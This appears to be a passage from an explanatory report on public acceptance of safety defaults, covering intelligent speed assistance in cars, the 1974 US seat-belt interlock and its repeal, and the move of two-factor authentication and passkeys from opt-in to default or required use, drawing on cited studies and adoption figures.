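Another way to make sound more tolerable is to use it less. American drivers who had the audible warning on were more likely to have set it to start well above the limit than those with only the visual one. IIHS suggested that carmakers set the sound to start by default at 5 or 10 mph over the limit, or preferably at a percentage over it, so that it still works on slow residential streets. European rules, by contrast, let manufacturers add a tolerance of at most 3%, so a driver doing 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone can hear the sound after six seconds,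 which many people would call a nuisance alert.

### How a system can be right 91% of the time and still seem unreliable

Some warnings are wrong. To pass the EU's road test, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance driven, and for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways). In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers, tested three cars in real traffic and also counted how often each responded correctly when the limit changed. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reported the results for the best and worst cars, and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* named those two cars.

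| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 (best) | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS (worst) | 91.3% | 74.3% |

A hypothetical 100 km drive is half on a motorway with a single limit and half on smaller roads. The limit changes 20 times, and the system gets 15 of the changes right. After each of the other five, it shows the wrong limit until the next sign, for a total of 9 km. It is therefore correct for 91% of the distance but only 75% of the changes. If the errors are spread evenly over the smaller roads, it is also correct for 82% of the distance there, so it passes the EU test.

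The long motorway stretch raises the distance score but gives the driver no new evidence that the system works. Drivers get that evidence when the limit changes, because they can compare the sign they just passed with the display. A limit change is also when a new error can set off a warning. If the car reads a 50 km/h limit as 30, a driver doing a legal 48 sees a flash and then hears a sound, or feels the car slow down. If it reads 30 as 50, the driver may speed without any warning, which is more dangerous but less annoying.

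False warnings are worst for drivers who keep to the limit, because every warning they hear is false. Habitual speeders hear correct warnings more often, but those are the ones they are least likely to want, so ISA can annoy them too.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineers argued that software should filter these out, which seems easy to do. Thatcham believes that repeated errors lead drivers to switch ISA off, but its test measured the cars' accuracy, not how drivers responded. The test covered only three cars, whose systems Thatcham considers representative of about 10% of those in new cars.

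An earlier draft of the EU rules would have made such results harder to overlook. ETSC's comments show that this draft set a minimum for correct responses to individual signs as well as for distance. ETSC wanted the minimum for signs to be 99% for those with a number on them and 95% for the rest, a standard even the BMW would have failed. The final road test uses distance alone. It also counts only signs that are undamaged, unobstructed and correctly placed, so systems may perform worse in ordinary driving than in the test.

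### What is known about use

The missing European figures would answer most of these questions. The regulation requires carmakers to report the share of time or distance that people drive with ISA on and off, separately for each type of response. They must also report how often drivers override the limit, which would help show whether a system that is on has any effect. The reports were due at least every six months for two years from July 2024. Carmakers may collect the data from test fleets or from customers who agree to share it, so even the full figures could overstate use. Independent surveys do not provide these figures either. The British results covered by Carscoops, for example, include no figure for ISA.

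Many buyers may not know that their car has intelligent speed assistance (ISA). In *The presentation of intelligent speed assistance systems in car showrooms*, Grozev, Rowe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 British car salespeople, who all said they presented ISA to customers. The researchers also asked 48 people who had bought a car with speed control whether a salesperson had presented it. Only eight (17%) remembered this happening, while 19 said that nobody had presented it and 21 could not remember. The buyers had probably not dealt with the salespeople interviewed, who were also likely to be unusually keen on ISA because they had volunteered to talk about it. The salespeople's formal training had dealt more with how the system works and how to turn it on and off than with why a driver would want it.

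ISA is on by default, so drivers who have never heard of it leave it running, but they could easily think the car is faulty when ISA first slows it down. Many of the buyers were surprised when their car began to slow. Buyers and salespeople said people worried about losing control of the car. Some salespeople responded by demonstrating the override, even to customers who had little interest in using it, because knowing about it reassured these customers.

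That worry seems to be stronger before people have driven with ISA. Most American drivers in the IIHS survey were open to speed warnings, but only about half would accept a car that slowed itself down. The Leeds participants, who had just tried both speed control and warning sounds in a simulator, were more satisfied with speed control. Drivers in commercial fleets have used ISA for longer. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, gathered reports from 13 fleets that use active ISA, the kind that resists or prevents speeding, usually with devices added after purchase. Most managers said that drivers were wary at first, citing loss of control, privacy and safety, but became more accepting with time. Speeding and related violations also fell.

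These drivers had not chosen the system, so the results do not come only from the people most willing to use it. But fleet operators had chosen it, and the drivers' feelings were reported mainly by their managers. An employee who stops complaining may have come to like the system or just given up. Drivers also gained benefits that private motorists may value less, such as protection from tickets and disciplinary action. And private owners can resist compulsion in ways that employees cannot, as American car buyers did with the 1974 seat-belt interlock.

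The fleets had the same accuracy problem as Thatcham's cars. Their main difficulty was wrong limits where the limit changes, such as at slip roads and roadworks. Most said these errors were corrected within 15 minutes to 24 hours. Some also added a margin above the limit or a temporary override. Private drivers have no fleet manager to report a wrong limit to, even if they meet it every day on the way to work, and the EU rules require free map updates only once a year. Quick corrections may partly explain why acceptance grew in the fleets. If so, private drivers may not accept ISA as readily.

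### Ratings that try to reward acceptance

Safety ratings can push carmakers beyond the legal minimum. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, had already rated the speed assistance "adequate" in the MG and in the BMW's sister model, the 5 Series, after a 60-mile road drive and track tests. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) replaces this with a drive of at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. It awards two points for accuracy by distance and two for accuracy by event. Any change in the display counts as an event, so a car loses marks for showing a limit that doesn't exist as well as for missing a real one.

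The protocol gives the pass mark for events as "> 80 -10%". A result like the MG's 74.3% would earn nothing if this means 80%, and two points if it means 70%. Accuracy at limit changes is worth only those two of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, the same as continuous updates of the speed limit data.

Euro NCAP also treats warnings and control differently. The limit display and a flashing visual warning, the least annoying part of the system, must be on at the start of every journey, and a driver must not be able to turn them off with one short button press. The lane system inspections suggest that this extra step will raise use, at least among drivers who are tempted to turn the warning off. Speed control is more forceful and earns more points, up to eight, but it may be opt-in, and the driver must be able to turn it on or off easily at any time.

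Euro NCAP's development director, Matthew Avery, has announced that from 2029 the organisation wants to mark down cars whose driver aids beep too much (Baut, 2026, *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?*). Euro NCAP had awarded points for such aids for years.

In the United States, where no law requires ISA, IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) aims to balance effectiveness and acceptance. Testers turn the system off, restart the car and check that the system has come back on. They then drive past 25 and 45 mph signs at 5–9, 10–14 and at least 15 mph over the limit, and record the warnings. If drivers can set a tolerance, the testers choose the highest, restart the car and test with whatever setting remains. A generous tolerance therefore affects the result only if it persists after a restart. IIHS has not yet decided how to score the tests.

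The draft uses a closed track with clearly visible signs, so it would not detect most of the errors that Thatcham found. A more basic limitation, which Euro NCAP's protocol shares, is that it rewards features that ought to make drivers keep ISA on, such as accuracy or a reset at every start, but does not score how many drivers keep it on. The data that European carmakers already have to report could supply that measure if the Commission released them by make and model.

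## The seat-belt interlock of 1974

For about 14 months, US rules required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. This seat-belt interlock roughly doubled belt use. It also annoyed owners so much that about a third of them reported having it disconnected, and Congress ended the requirement in October 1974. Unlike the European rules on speed assistance, which let drivers turn the system off for a trip, the interlock rule gave drivers no approved way to turn it off.

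### Belts that few people wore

After Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, federal rules required carmakers to fit lap and shoulder belts, but most people didn't wear them. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports that before the 1972 models, about one in five occupants wore lap belts and one in twenty wore shoulder belts. It also cites an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths in 1972.

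NHTSA preferred protection that works without any action by the occupant, such as airbags. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose between automatic protection and a flashing light with a buzzer, which ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Almost all of them chose the buzzer. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that drivers got around it by leaving the belt buckled and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it could not retract.

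Early studies disagreed about whether the buzzer increased belt use. Cohen and Brown (1973) listed several of them in *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*. Ford found that 54% of owners with the buzzer wore belts, against 29% of those without it. IIHS found almost no difference: 18% with the buzzer and 16% without it.

### One trial with rental cars

NHTSA required an interlock from 15 August 1973 as an interim measure because airbags had been delayed. The driver had to sit down, fasten the belt and start the engine, in that order. A seat sensor and a logic circuit checked the order, so drivers could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat. The lap and shoulder belts also became a single piece, so anyone who fastened one normally wore both.

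The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded comparison of these systems from before the rule, by Cohen and Brown. Between September 1972 and January 1973, they fitted four systems in turn to rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina. A counter in the boot recorded how often people started the engine and how often they pulled out the belt. The researchers also questioned 833 renters, nearly all when they returned their cars.

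| System | Renters | Trips with a belt, by counter | Wore shoulder belt on most short trips, by own report | Would disconnect it in their own car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 152 | 23% | 3% | Not asked |
| Light and buzzer | 300 | 51% | 7% | 30% |
| One-piece belt, light, buzzer and order check | 287 | 49% | 63% | 34% |
| The same with the interlock | 94 | 56% | 78% | 33% |

The three systems with a warning did not differ significantly in measured use, so the trial did not show that an interlock works better than a buzzer. The trial could easily have missed a real difference, because only 94 renters drove with the interlock. Those renters also wore shoulder belts more often in their own cars than the other groups did, which may have made the interlock look more effective than it was. Shoulder-belt use rose far more, but most of that increase came with the one-piece belt, before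 the researchers added the interlock.

Renters had little reason to tamper with a car they would soon return. A third of them said they would disconnect the interlock in their own car, a forecast that proved accurate. Cohen and Brown reported this resistance but still concluded that the best approach for the time being was "structured compliance", meaning good belts with devices that drivers could not decline.

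### Belt use rose, then fell

The Transportation Research Board summarises a 1975 study by Robertson of private cars at 138 sites in and around six American cities. In 1974 models, 59% of drivers wore a belt, and 48% wore both lap and shoulder belts. In 1973 models, which had only the buzzer, 28% wore a belt and 7% wore both. Among 1972 models, drivers wore belts in 25% of the cars with a buzzer and 23% of those without one, so the buzzer apparently did very little outside rental fleets.

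Westefeld and Phillips tracked the same cars for longer. Their observers stood at junctions in 19 cities and looked into stationary cars, and state registration records confirmed the model years. In February 1974, 64% of the people in the front of 1974 models wore both belts, but by October only 41% did. Their *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976) extended the series to June 1975, when the figure was 35%. In 1973 models, the figure stayed below 10% throughout.

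The one-piece belt explains part of the difference between model years, since people who would once have fastened only a lap belt now wore the shoulder belt too. But the new system also changed some people's habits. Of 1,284 owners who wore a belt less than half the time, or never, in an older car, 52% said they wore one in their 1974 model.

Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third (33%) said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind them or hooking it to the door handle. A further 23% would have liked to disable it but had not, most often because they had never got round to it. These answers seem reliable because 51% of the drivers said they wore both belts, the same share that the observers had counted on the street.

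Disabling was more common among drivers who had owned the car longer or drove more. Of those who had owned it for up to six months, 30% reported disabling, compared with 40% after 15 to 18 months. Of those who drove at least 20,000 miles a year, 43% reported it, compared with 28% of those who drove under 10,000. The General Motors drivers who later turned off their lane warnings showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the drivers most exposed to crashes also put up with the device most often.

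### Congress ends the requirement

The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) describes "widespread outrage" that reached every member of Congress. The site is written for car enthusiasts and tends to exaggerate, but the interviews support the general picture. Westefeld and Phillips found that 59% of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Even among drivers who usually wore both belts, 41% disliked it.

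On 27 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Carmakers could still fit either. NHTSA then required a light and a buzzer lasting four to eight seconds, a standard that seems to have had no research behind it. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, which the Transportation Research Board also describes, 13.1% of drivers with the eight-second reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those without a reminder.

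Because the law changed, Americans bought 1975 models with several systems. Early cars had the interlock. For a short time, carmakers sold cars with the interlock disconnected but the order check and a continuous light and buzzer still working. Later cars had only the short reminder. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 drivers of 1975 models, 1,115 of whom they had previously observed on the road.

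| System at delivery | Wore a belt, by own report | Wore a belt when observed | Later disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Continuous light and buzzer, with order check | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| No working warning | 24% | 31% | – |

Belt use was 15 to 20 percentage points higher among drivers with the continuous buzzer than among drivers with the interlock, although the interlock was in theory the stronger device. One reason is that owners who disabled the interlock often lost the warning light and buzzer too. By the time of the interviews, 36% of the cars delivered with an interlock had no working warning of any kind. The gap may overstate the buzzer's advantage, because nobody assigned the systems at random and the researchers relied on owners' memories of what their cars had at delivery. Still, the continuous buzzer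 may have been the more effective device, and Congress banned it along with the interlock.

### What owners objected to

Complaints about the interlock fell into four groups: it broke down, it required an awkward sequence of steps, the belts were uncomfortable, and people resented being forced to wear them. Only the last complaint clearly reflects a preference for control.

Malfunctions affected 19% of the 1974 drivers. For 9% of all drivers, the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt. This is an unusually serious false alarm because it can leave the driver stranded. But malfunctions cannot account for most of the resistance. Even if every affected driver had disabled the interlock, that would explain 19 of the 33 percentage points, and about half of them had got the fault repaired.

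Having to buckle up before starting the car was a problem for people who wanted to warm up the engine, work on it or move the car a few feet in the driveway. About 13% of the drivers who disabled or fooled the interlock gave this as a reason, and about a quarter complained of inconvenience more generally. Many willing belt-wearers must have found the order unnatural too, since later General Motors data that the Transportation Research Board cites shows that 70% of drivers buckle up some time after starting the car. This objection is mostly about friction, although being told what order to do things in may also have irritated people.

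Discomfort came up as often as inconvenience, and 46% of all the drivers called the shoulder belt uncomfortable. Differences between makes suggest that discomfort affected belt use. People in Chryslers wore both belts 38% of the time, compared with 51% in General Motors cars, and Chrysler owners complained much more that the belts locked or were too short. The two companies' customers may have differed in other ways, but the law applied equally to both, so compulsion cannot explain the gap.

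About one in ten of those who disabled or fooled the interlock said they opposed it on principle. Another fifth or so were generally negative about it, which may have included some resentment at being forced. Some people may also have given a practical reason when the real one was pride. The 1975 models with a continuous buzzer allow a rough estimate of how much being forced mattered. They kept the same order check but would start without a fastened belt, and owners disabled the system in 20% of them, compared with 36% of the interlock cars. If the two groups of owners were otherwise alike, the interlock's ability to keep the car from starting accounts for at most 16 percentage points, and some of that must reflect breakdowns and cars stuck in driveways rather than resentment.

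The rental trial also suggests that, for most owners, discomfort and inconvenience were probably bigger reasons to disable the interlock than the wish for control. Renters were about as willing to disconnect a buzzer as an interlock, and fewer than 10% of those who drove with the interlock objected to it specifically. They complained most about the shoulder belt.

Resentment of the interlock probably mattered more in politics. Westefeld and Phillips reported that many people resented it because they felt forced to fasten their belts, and that the more active among them wrote to their representatives in Congress. A fairly small group can have a large effect this way if few people defend the rule. More than half of the drivers had either disabled the interlock or wanted to, and many regular belt-wearers were not fond of it.

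### What raised belt use afterwards

The interlock had a small lasting effect on belt use. Automotive Fleet reported a later government survey in which 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24.2% in 1975 models and 21.1% in 1976 models. People in newer cars normally wear belts more often. The agency attributed the reversal to the interlock, even though owners had disconnected many of them.

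Belt laws had a much larger effect. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. The states missed the deadline, but by 1992 the laws covered 93% of Americans. Observed belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in 2002. The Transportation Research Board attributes the rise largely to the laws and well-publicised enforcement. Use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in the others. Other differences between the states may explain some of that gap.

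These laws also forced people to wear belts, even though Americans in a 1978 survey had preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that "force" behaviour, whether interlocks or fines. So compulsion alone does not explain why the interlock failed. A faulty interlock sensor could stop a belted driver's car from starting, while a belt law only punishes some of the people who break it. Belt laws also arrived state by state, and enforcement grew stronger as more people came to wear belts. The interlock arrived in a single model year, when very few people wore belts and many doubted their value.

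A mandatory safeguard needs public consent to last, because the people it governs can disable it or vote against it. The seat-belt laws survived even though many drivers were reluctant, but the interlock lacked support even among many people who complied with it.

Better reminders helped as well. In early research, Ford's BeltMinder, which flashes and chimes on and off for up to five minutes, raised drivers' belt use by 7%. Such systems suit people who wear belts only some of the time, since these people often just forget. In a government telephone survey around that time, part-time users made up a fifth of drivers, while people who rarely or never wore a belt made up about 4%. Persuading that smaller group probably takes something more forceful.

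IIHS later tested a milder interlock, which lets the engine start but prevents the driver from shifting into gear until the occupants have fastened their belts. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes the trial of 32 people in Maryland who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt and who admitted that they did not always buckle up. The institute concluded that such an interlock could raise belt use. The design also removes one of the main complaints from 1974, since a driver can warm up the engine without a belt. But the volunteers knew they were in a study and drove a Chevrolet Cruze chosen for it. Like the renters in Fayetteville, they had much less reason to disable the device than people who live with it for years.

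American regulators have since returned to long warnings instead of interlocks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a sound of at least 30 seconds at the start of a trip if someone in either front outer seat is unbelted. Above about 6 mph, the sound must continue until that person buckles up. For the rear seats, a display must show the driver which belts, or how many, are in use, and a sound must play if a passenger unfastens one during the trip. NHTSA expects the rule to save about 50 lives a year. The number is small partly because 91.6% of people in front seats and 81.7% in rear seats already wore belts in 2022.

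Carmakers originally had until September 2026 to comply for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. They argued that they needed more time to redesign instrument panels and test software. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), an interim rule, moved both dates to 1 September 2028. The agency planned to issue a final rule after public comment. The vast majority of new cars already go well beyond the old minimum, sounding or flashing a front-seat warning for at least 90 seconds. NHTSA takes the spread of these longer warnings as evidence that buyers accept them.

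## Two-factor authentication, from opt-in to automatic enrolment

When online services made two-factor authentication optional, very few people turned it on. It was active on about 6% of Google accounts in a sample from 2014–15, and on under 3% of active Twitter accounts in 2021. Better-designed prompts helped only a little. In 2021 Google began turning it on for people automatically, and by the following February it had enrolled more than 150 million of them. This probably made many accounts safer, though the published figures don't measure how much.

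### What a second factor stops and what it costs

Anyone who obtains a password can usually log in with it from anywhere. Thieves collect passwords from stolen company databases and fake login pages (phishing), and try them on other sites because people reuse passwords. With two-factor authentication, the thief also needs something only the owner should have, usually the phone that receives a one-time code.

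In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) cite Microsoft's claim that two-factor authentication can prevent 99.9% of account hacks, but they also describe ways around it. A fake login page can ask for the code as well as the password. A thief can take over the victim's phone number by getting it moved to another SIM card. Some services let the user approve a login by tapping a notification, and people who have approved many of their own logins may approve a thief's out of habit. One remedy for this form of alert fatigue is to make the user pick the right code out of three.

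Users have to set up the second factor and then spend time on it when they log in. Much of the evidence on this comes from American universities that made two-factor authentication mandatory, and Golla and colleagues summarise their experience. Researchers analysed millions of login records from the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley, and estimated that the average user spent tens of minutes a year on the second factor. About one attempt in twenty failed, mostly because the user gave up or mistyped the code.

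Being locked out is a less frequent but much bigger burden that the average doesn't reflect. At Brigham Young University, half of the 4,275 people who answered a survey a year after the mandate said they had been locked out of their account at least once. Someone who loses a phone the night before a deadline is in much the same position as a driver in 1974 whose car would not start because of a faulty interlock, even with the seat belt fastened.

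Break-ins are rare, so nearly every request for a code goes to the account's rightful owner and is unnecessary. Services can reduce these requests by asking for a code only when a login looks unusual. Facebook, for example, asks for a code when someone logs in from a device it does not recognise.

### How few people opted in

Google's password-recovery page once showed anyone who entered an address whether that account had two-factor authentication on. Petsas, Tsirantonakis and colleagues (2015), in *Two-factor Authentication*, used this to measure adoption without surveying users. From October 2014 to January 2015, their program entered up to 1,800 addresses a day, stopping each time before it triggered a password reset. Of 101,047 valid accounts, 6.39% had two-factor authentication on.

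The addresses came from a list of almost 5 million that had leaked in September 2014. Google had advised people on the list to turn on two-factor authentication, so Petsas and colleagues expected an unusually high rate of use. But the list may also have contained many abandoned accounts, which would lower the rate.

Most people without two-factor authentication had already given Google a phone number, so turning it on would have been a small step. About 62% of the accounts could be recovered by phone but did not have the feature. Few people who turned it on later turned it off. When Petsas and colleagues rechecked 6,225 accounts that had it on, 1.85% had turned it off, and the share was 2.8% among those rechecked after at least three months. Most of the account holders without two-factor authentication had probably never tried it, unlike the many drivers who tried lane departure warnings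 and rejected them.

Companies' own figures were no better. Golla and colleagues report that Dropbox put adoption at under 1% in 2016, and Google at under 10% in 2018. Twitter published its rate regularly. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reported that 2.3% of active Twitter accounts had at least one type of second factor in the second half of 2020. X's *Account Security* gives 2.5% for the next half-year and 2.6% for the second half of 2021, a pace at which Twitter would have needed about 25 years to reach 10%.

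A well-publicised hack could prompt a small share of users to turn on two-factor authentication. Petsas and colleagues quote Google engineers as saying that nearly a quarter of a million accounts added it in the two days after the journalist Mat Honan described how hackers had wrecked his digital life. That was fewer than one in a thousand of Google's users at the time.

### What better prompts achieved on Facebook

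Golla and colleagues ran four experiments on American Facebook users who did not have two-factor authentication. Each person saw one version of a prompt at the top of their news feed, with a blue "Turn On" button that started the set-up. The first experiment combined three headlines with three explanatory texts, making nine versions. Each of the other three used the best wording from the first and changed one design feature.

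| Change to the prompt | People in the experiment | Effect on clicks to turn it on |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "You can increase your protection against account hacking" | 697,212 | +33% |
| Headline: "Your security is our responsibility" | Same experiment | No significant effect |
| Text explaining when Facebook would ask for a code | Same experiment | +28% |
| Text saying that set-up takes "just a few minutes" | Same experiment | No effect |
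| The user's first name in the headline | 609,327 | +26% |
| Prompt covers the whole news feed | 562,459 | +22% |
| A grey "Not Now" button next to "Turn On" | 620,678 | +11% |

Golla and colleagues read the first result as evidence that people protect themselves more when they feel responsible for their own security. But the headline that produced this result was also the only one to mention hacking, so fear of hackers could explain some or all of the gain. Facebook's reputation may have weakened the headline about the company's responsibility. Gizmodo had reported that Facebook sent notification texts to phone numbers people had provided for two-factor authentication.

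Of the two texts about effort, the one that promised a quick set-up had no effect, perhaps because a few minutes doesn't sound quick. The one that worked told people that Facebook would ask for a code only after a login from an unfamiliar device. Many of them may have assumed that they would need a code every time, in which case the text corrected their overestimate of the effort. It may also have reassured people who did not see why Facebook wanted their phone number.

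More people accepted when the prompt included a "Not Now" button, even though the button made it easier to refuse. Golla and colleagues suggest that openly offering the choice increases trust. This would fit a preference for control, but the grey "Not Now" button may also have made the blue one stand out.

All these gains are relative to a very small base. With the plainest wording, only about 1% of people clicked, so a gain of a third amounts to about three more people in every thousand. If the effects of all five successful changes multiplied, clicks would rise by a factor of

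1.33 × 1.28 × 1.26 × 1.22 × 1.11 ≈ 2.9

to roughly 3% of the people who saw the prompt. Nobody tested all five together against the plainest version, and some who clicked never finished the set-up. Showing the prompt again would reach more people, but Golla and colleagues warn that repetition could make them stop noticing it.

Most people who turned on two-factor authentication after a prompt kept it on. After 90 days, 95.2% of those who had turned it on in the experiments still had it on, compared with about 88% of people who had turned it on without a prompt in the same period. The two groups may differ in other ways, since some of the unprompted users could have been reacting to a scare that soon passed.

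### Google turns it on for its users

In 2021 Google began turning on two-factor authentication, which it calls 2-Step Verification (2SV), by default for accounts that already had suitable recovery details, such as a phone number. Users could turn it off. Kim (2022), who directed account security at Google, announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and had also required the second step for over 2 million YouTube creators. Kim advised everyone else to turn it on themselves, saying Google would otherwise do it for them.

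A prompt that 3% of people click would have to reach 5 billion people to get 150 million clicks. Part of the difference is inertia, since automatic enrolment protects people who do nothing. But Google also did the set-up for them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the default from the effect of easier set-up. Google could do this because so many users had already given it a phone number. Kim didn't say how many people later turned the feature off.

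Kim also reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts "among those users". This is the best-known evidence that default-on account security works, but it didn't come from a randomised experiment, and several other things could have contributed to the drop.

Kim did not say what the 50% was measured against. If Google compared the accounts with their own past, the fall would also include the effects of any other defences introduced in that period and any change in attackers' behaviour. If it compared them with accounts it had not enrolled, the two groups already differed. People who have added a phone number are probably more careful or more active than those who haven't, and the number itself helps Google check a suspicious login.

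Opting out also makes the figure harder to interpret. If Google counted only the people who kept the second step, it left out those who found it troublesome, who may have faced different risks. If it counted everyone it had enrolled, the figure understates how well the second step protects those who use it. The YouTube creators complicate the figure too, because they could not opt out and their channels are valuable to thieves.

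Google could have avoided these problems by enrolling a random half of a large group of accounts that were ready for enrolment, then counting the break-ins in both halves, including accounts whose owners later opted out. It was enrolling people in stages anyway, so the delay for the other half could have been short.

Even without such a test, a large benefit is plausible, because a stolen password alone can't open an account that requires a code. But 50% is far below Microsoft's 99.9%. Some users will have opted out, and some thieves will have stolen the code along with the password or tricked their way past it. The two companies may also have counted different kinds of attack.

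### When customers choose and when providers require it

Companies that buy online services face the same decision on behalf of other people. Snowflake stores and analyses data for thousands of businesses, and until 2024 it left two-factor authentication to its customers. Users had to enrol themselves, and administrators had no simple way to require it of everyone. That year thieves used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts that had no second factor, and copied large amounts of data. Malware had taken the passwords from users' computers, in some cases years earlier. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

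The people whose data the thieves took, such as customers of the American phone company AT&T, had no say in whether employees used a second factor. An employee who skips it saves a little time, while most of the harm from a break-in falls on others. Even an employee who weighed the choice sensibly might therefore leave it off, which is an argument for not leaving the decision to individual users.

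After the thefts, Snowflake let administrators require two-factor authentication. It then made this requirement the default for people in new customer accounts from October 2024, and announced that it would phase out password-only logins. Also in October 2024, Microsoft began requiring a second factor for administrators who sign in to its Azure cloud portal.

In 2023 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, began requiring two-factor authentication from people who contribute code. One hacked account there can spread malicious code to everyone who uses a popular project. GitHub later reported that nearly 95% of those it had asked that year had complied. Some of the rest may have stopped using the site. Requests for help with two-factor authentication fell overall, which GitHub credited to research and design work before the launch.

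Facebook's owner required two-factor authentication only for people whom hackers were especially likely to target, such as journalists, human rights defenders and government officials. *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (Gleicher, 2021) describes the programme, which gave these users 14 days to enrol and had enrolled more than 9 million people by May 2022. A narrow mandate like this inconveniences the people with most to gain from the protection.

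The universities' experience suggests that users complain about a mandate but tolerate it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected over 2,000 survey responses. People found the new system annoying, and some called it a significant hindrance to their daily routine, but they also found it fairly easy to use and thought it made their accounts more secure. Researchers at Indiana University still recommended requiring two-factor authentication only for a few sensitive services.

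Compliance is also easier to enforce online than in a car. Owners of 1974 models could unplug the interlock's seat sensor and drive away, but a user who refuses the second factor can't get into the account. This strict enforcement makes the mandate effective, but it also makes lockouts more serious, because a person with a broken phone has no approved way around the requirement either.

Providers have since begun to require stronger second factors. Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026) told the university's users that Microsoft will end codes by text message and phone call on 1 February 2027. Since September, people who rely on those codes have seen a prompt to switch when they log in. Clicking "Not now" postpones the prompt for only 24 hours. As with speed assistance in European cars, people can easily refuse once but will find it tedious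 to keep refusing. Unlike the European rules, this arrangement lets them refuse only until the codes end.

Few large organisations now rely mainly on passwords alone. In a survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, published in FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), only 11% said their employees mostly signed in with just a password. Another 28% named a password plus an authenticator app, and 18% a password plus a code by text or email. Most of the others used smart cards or passkeys. These are managers' answers rather than login records, but that can't explain so large a contrast with Twitter's 2.6%. Unlike Twitter, which left the choice to its users, employers can require a second factor.

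### Passkeys, which take less effort than a password

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device or in a password manager, rather than adding a step to the login. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It works only on the website it was made for, so attackers can't steal it with a fake login page.

Logging in with a passkey is faster than with other methods. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) combines data from nine companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Passkey logins took an average of 8.5 seconds and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. The companies also had 81% fewer help-desk incidents about logging in. The alliance, an industry association, promotes passkeys, and companies with worse results had less reason to take part.

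Passkeys have spread quickly, as we would expect if friction were the main reason people avoid account security, but people still use them for only a minority of logins. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data for the year to June 2026 from Dashlane, a company that stores users' passwords and passkeys. The table shows these data alongside the alliance's two reports.

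| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in ten countries who say they have enabled a passkey | 75% | FIDO Alliance, 2026 survey |
| Adults who say they use passkeys whenever possible or most of the time | 49% | FIDO Alliance, 2026 survey |
| Dashlane users with at least one passkey | 57% | Muncaster |
| Accounts with a passkey at nine companies | 36% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 index |
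| Sign-ins with a passkey at nine companies | 26% | FIDO Alliance, 2025 index |
| Dashlane users' logins with a passkey | Google 28%, PayPal 18%, Amazon 17%, eBay 8% | Muncaster |

The figures fall as the measure gets closer to what people do each time they log in. Someone with a passkey on one account out of fifty counts fully in the first row and hardly at all in the last. The 11,000 adults surveyed may also have confused passkeys with other uses of a fingerprint or face scan. Dashlane's users have chosen a security product, so passkeys may make up an even smaller share of the general public's logins.

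Some people know about passkeys but face other obstacles to using them. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, describes a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password. Some of them may have had no choice, because employers decide which methods to support. Consumers don't always have a choice either, since one in four major services, including Netflix and Spotify, did not offer passkeys in June, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026).

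How a service presents passkeys seems to affect whether people use them. Google made them the default login for personal accounts in 2023, while still allowing passwords. SC Media reported that in Dashlane's 2025 data, passkey logins at Google had risen by 352%, while passkey use in general had doubled. Microsoft made the same change in May 2025, and Techlicious reported that passkey sign-ups there grew by 120% over three months. Amazon built enrolment into its sign-in process, and by October 2026 more than 500 million of its customers had enabled passkeys. None of these companies published data from a comparison group, and passkeys were spreading anyway when they made these changes.

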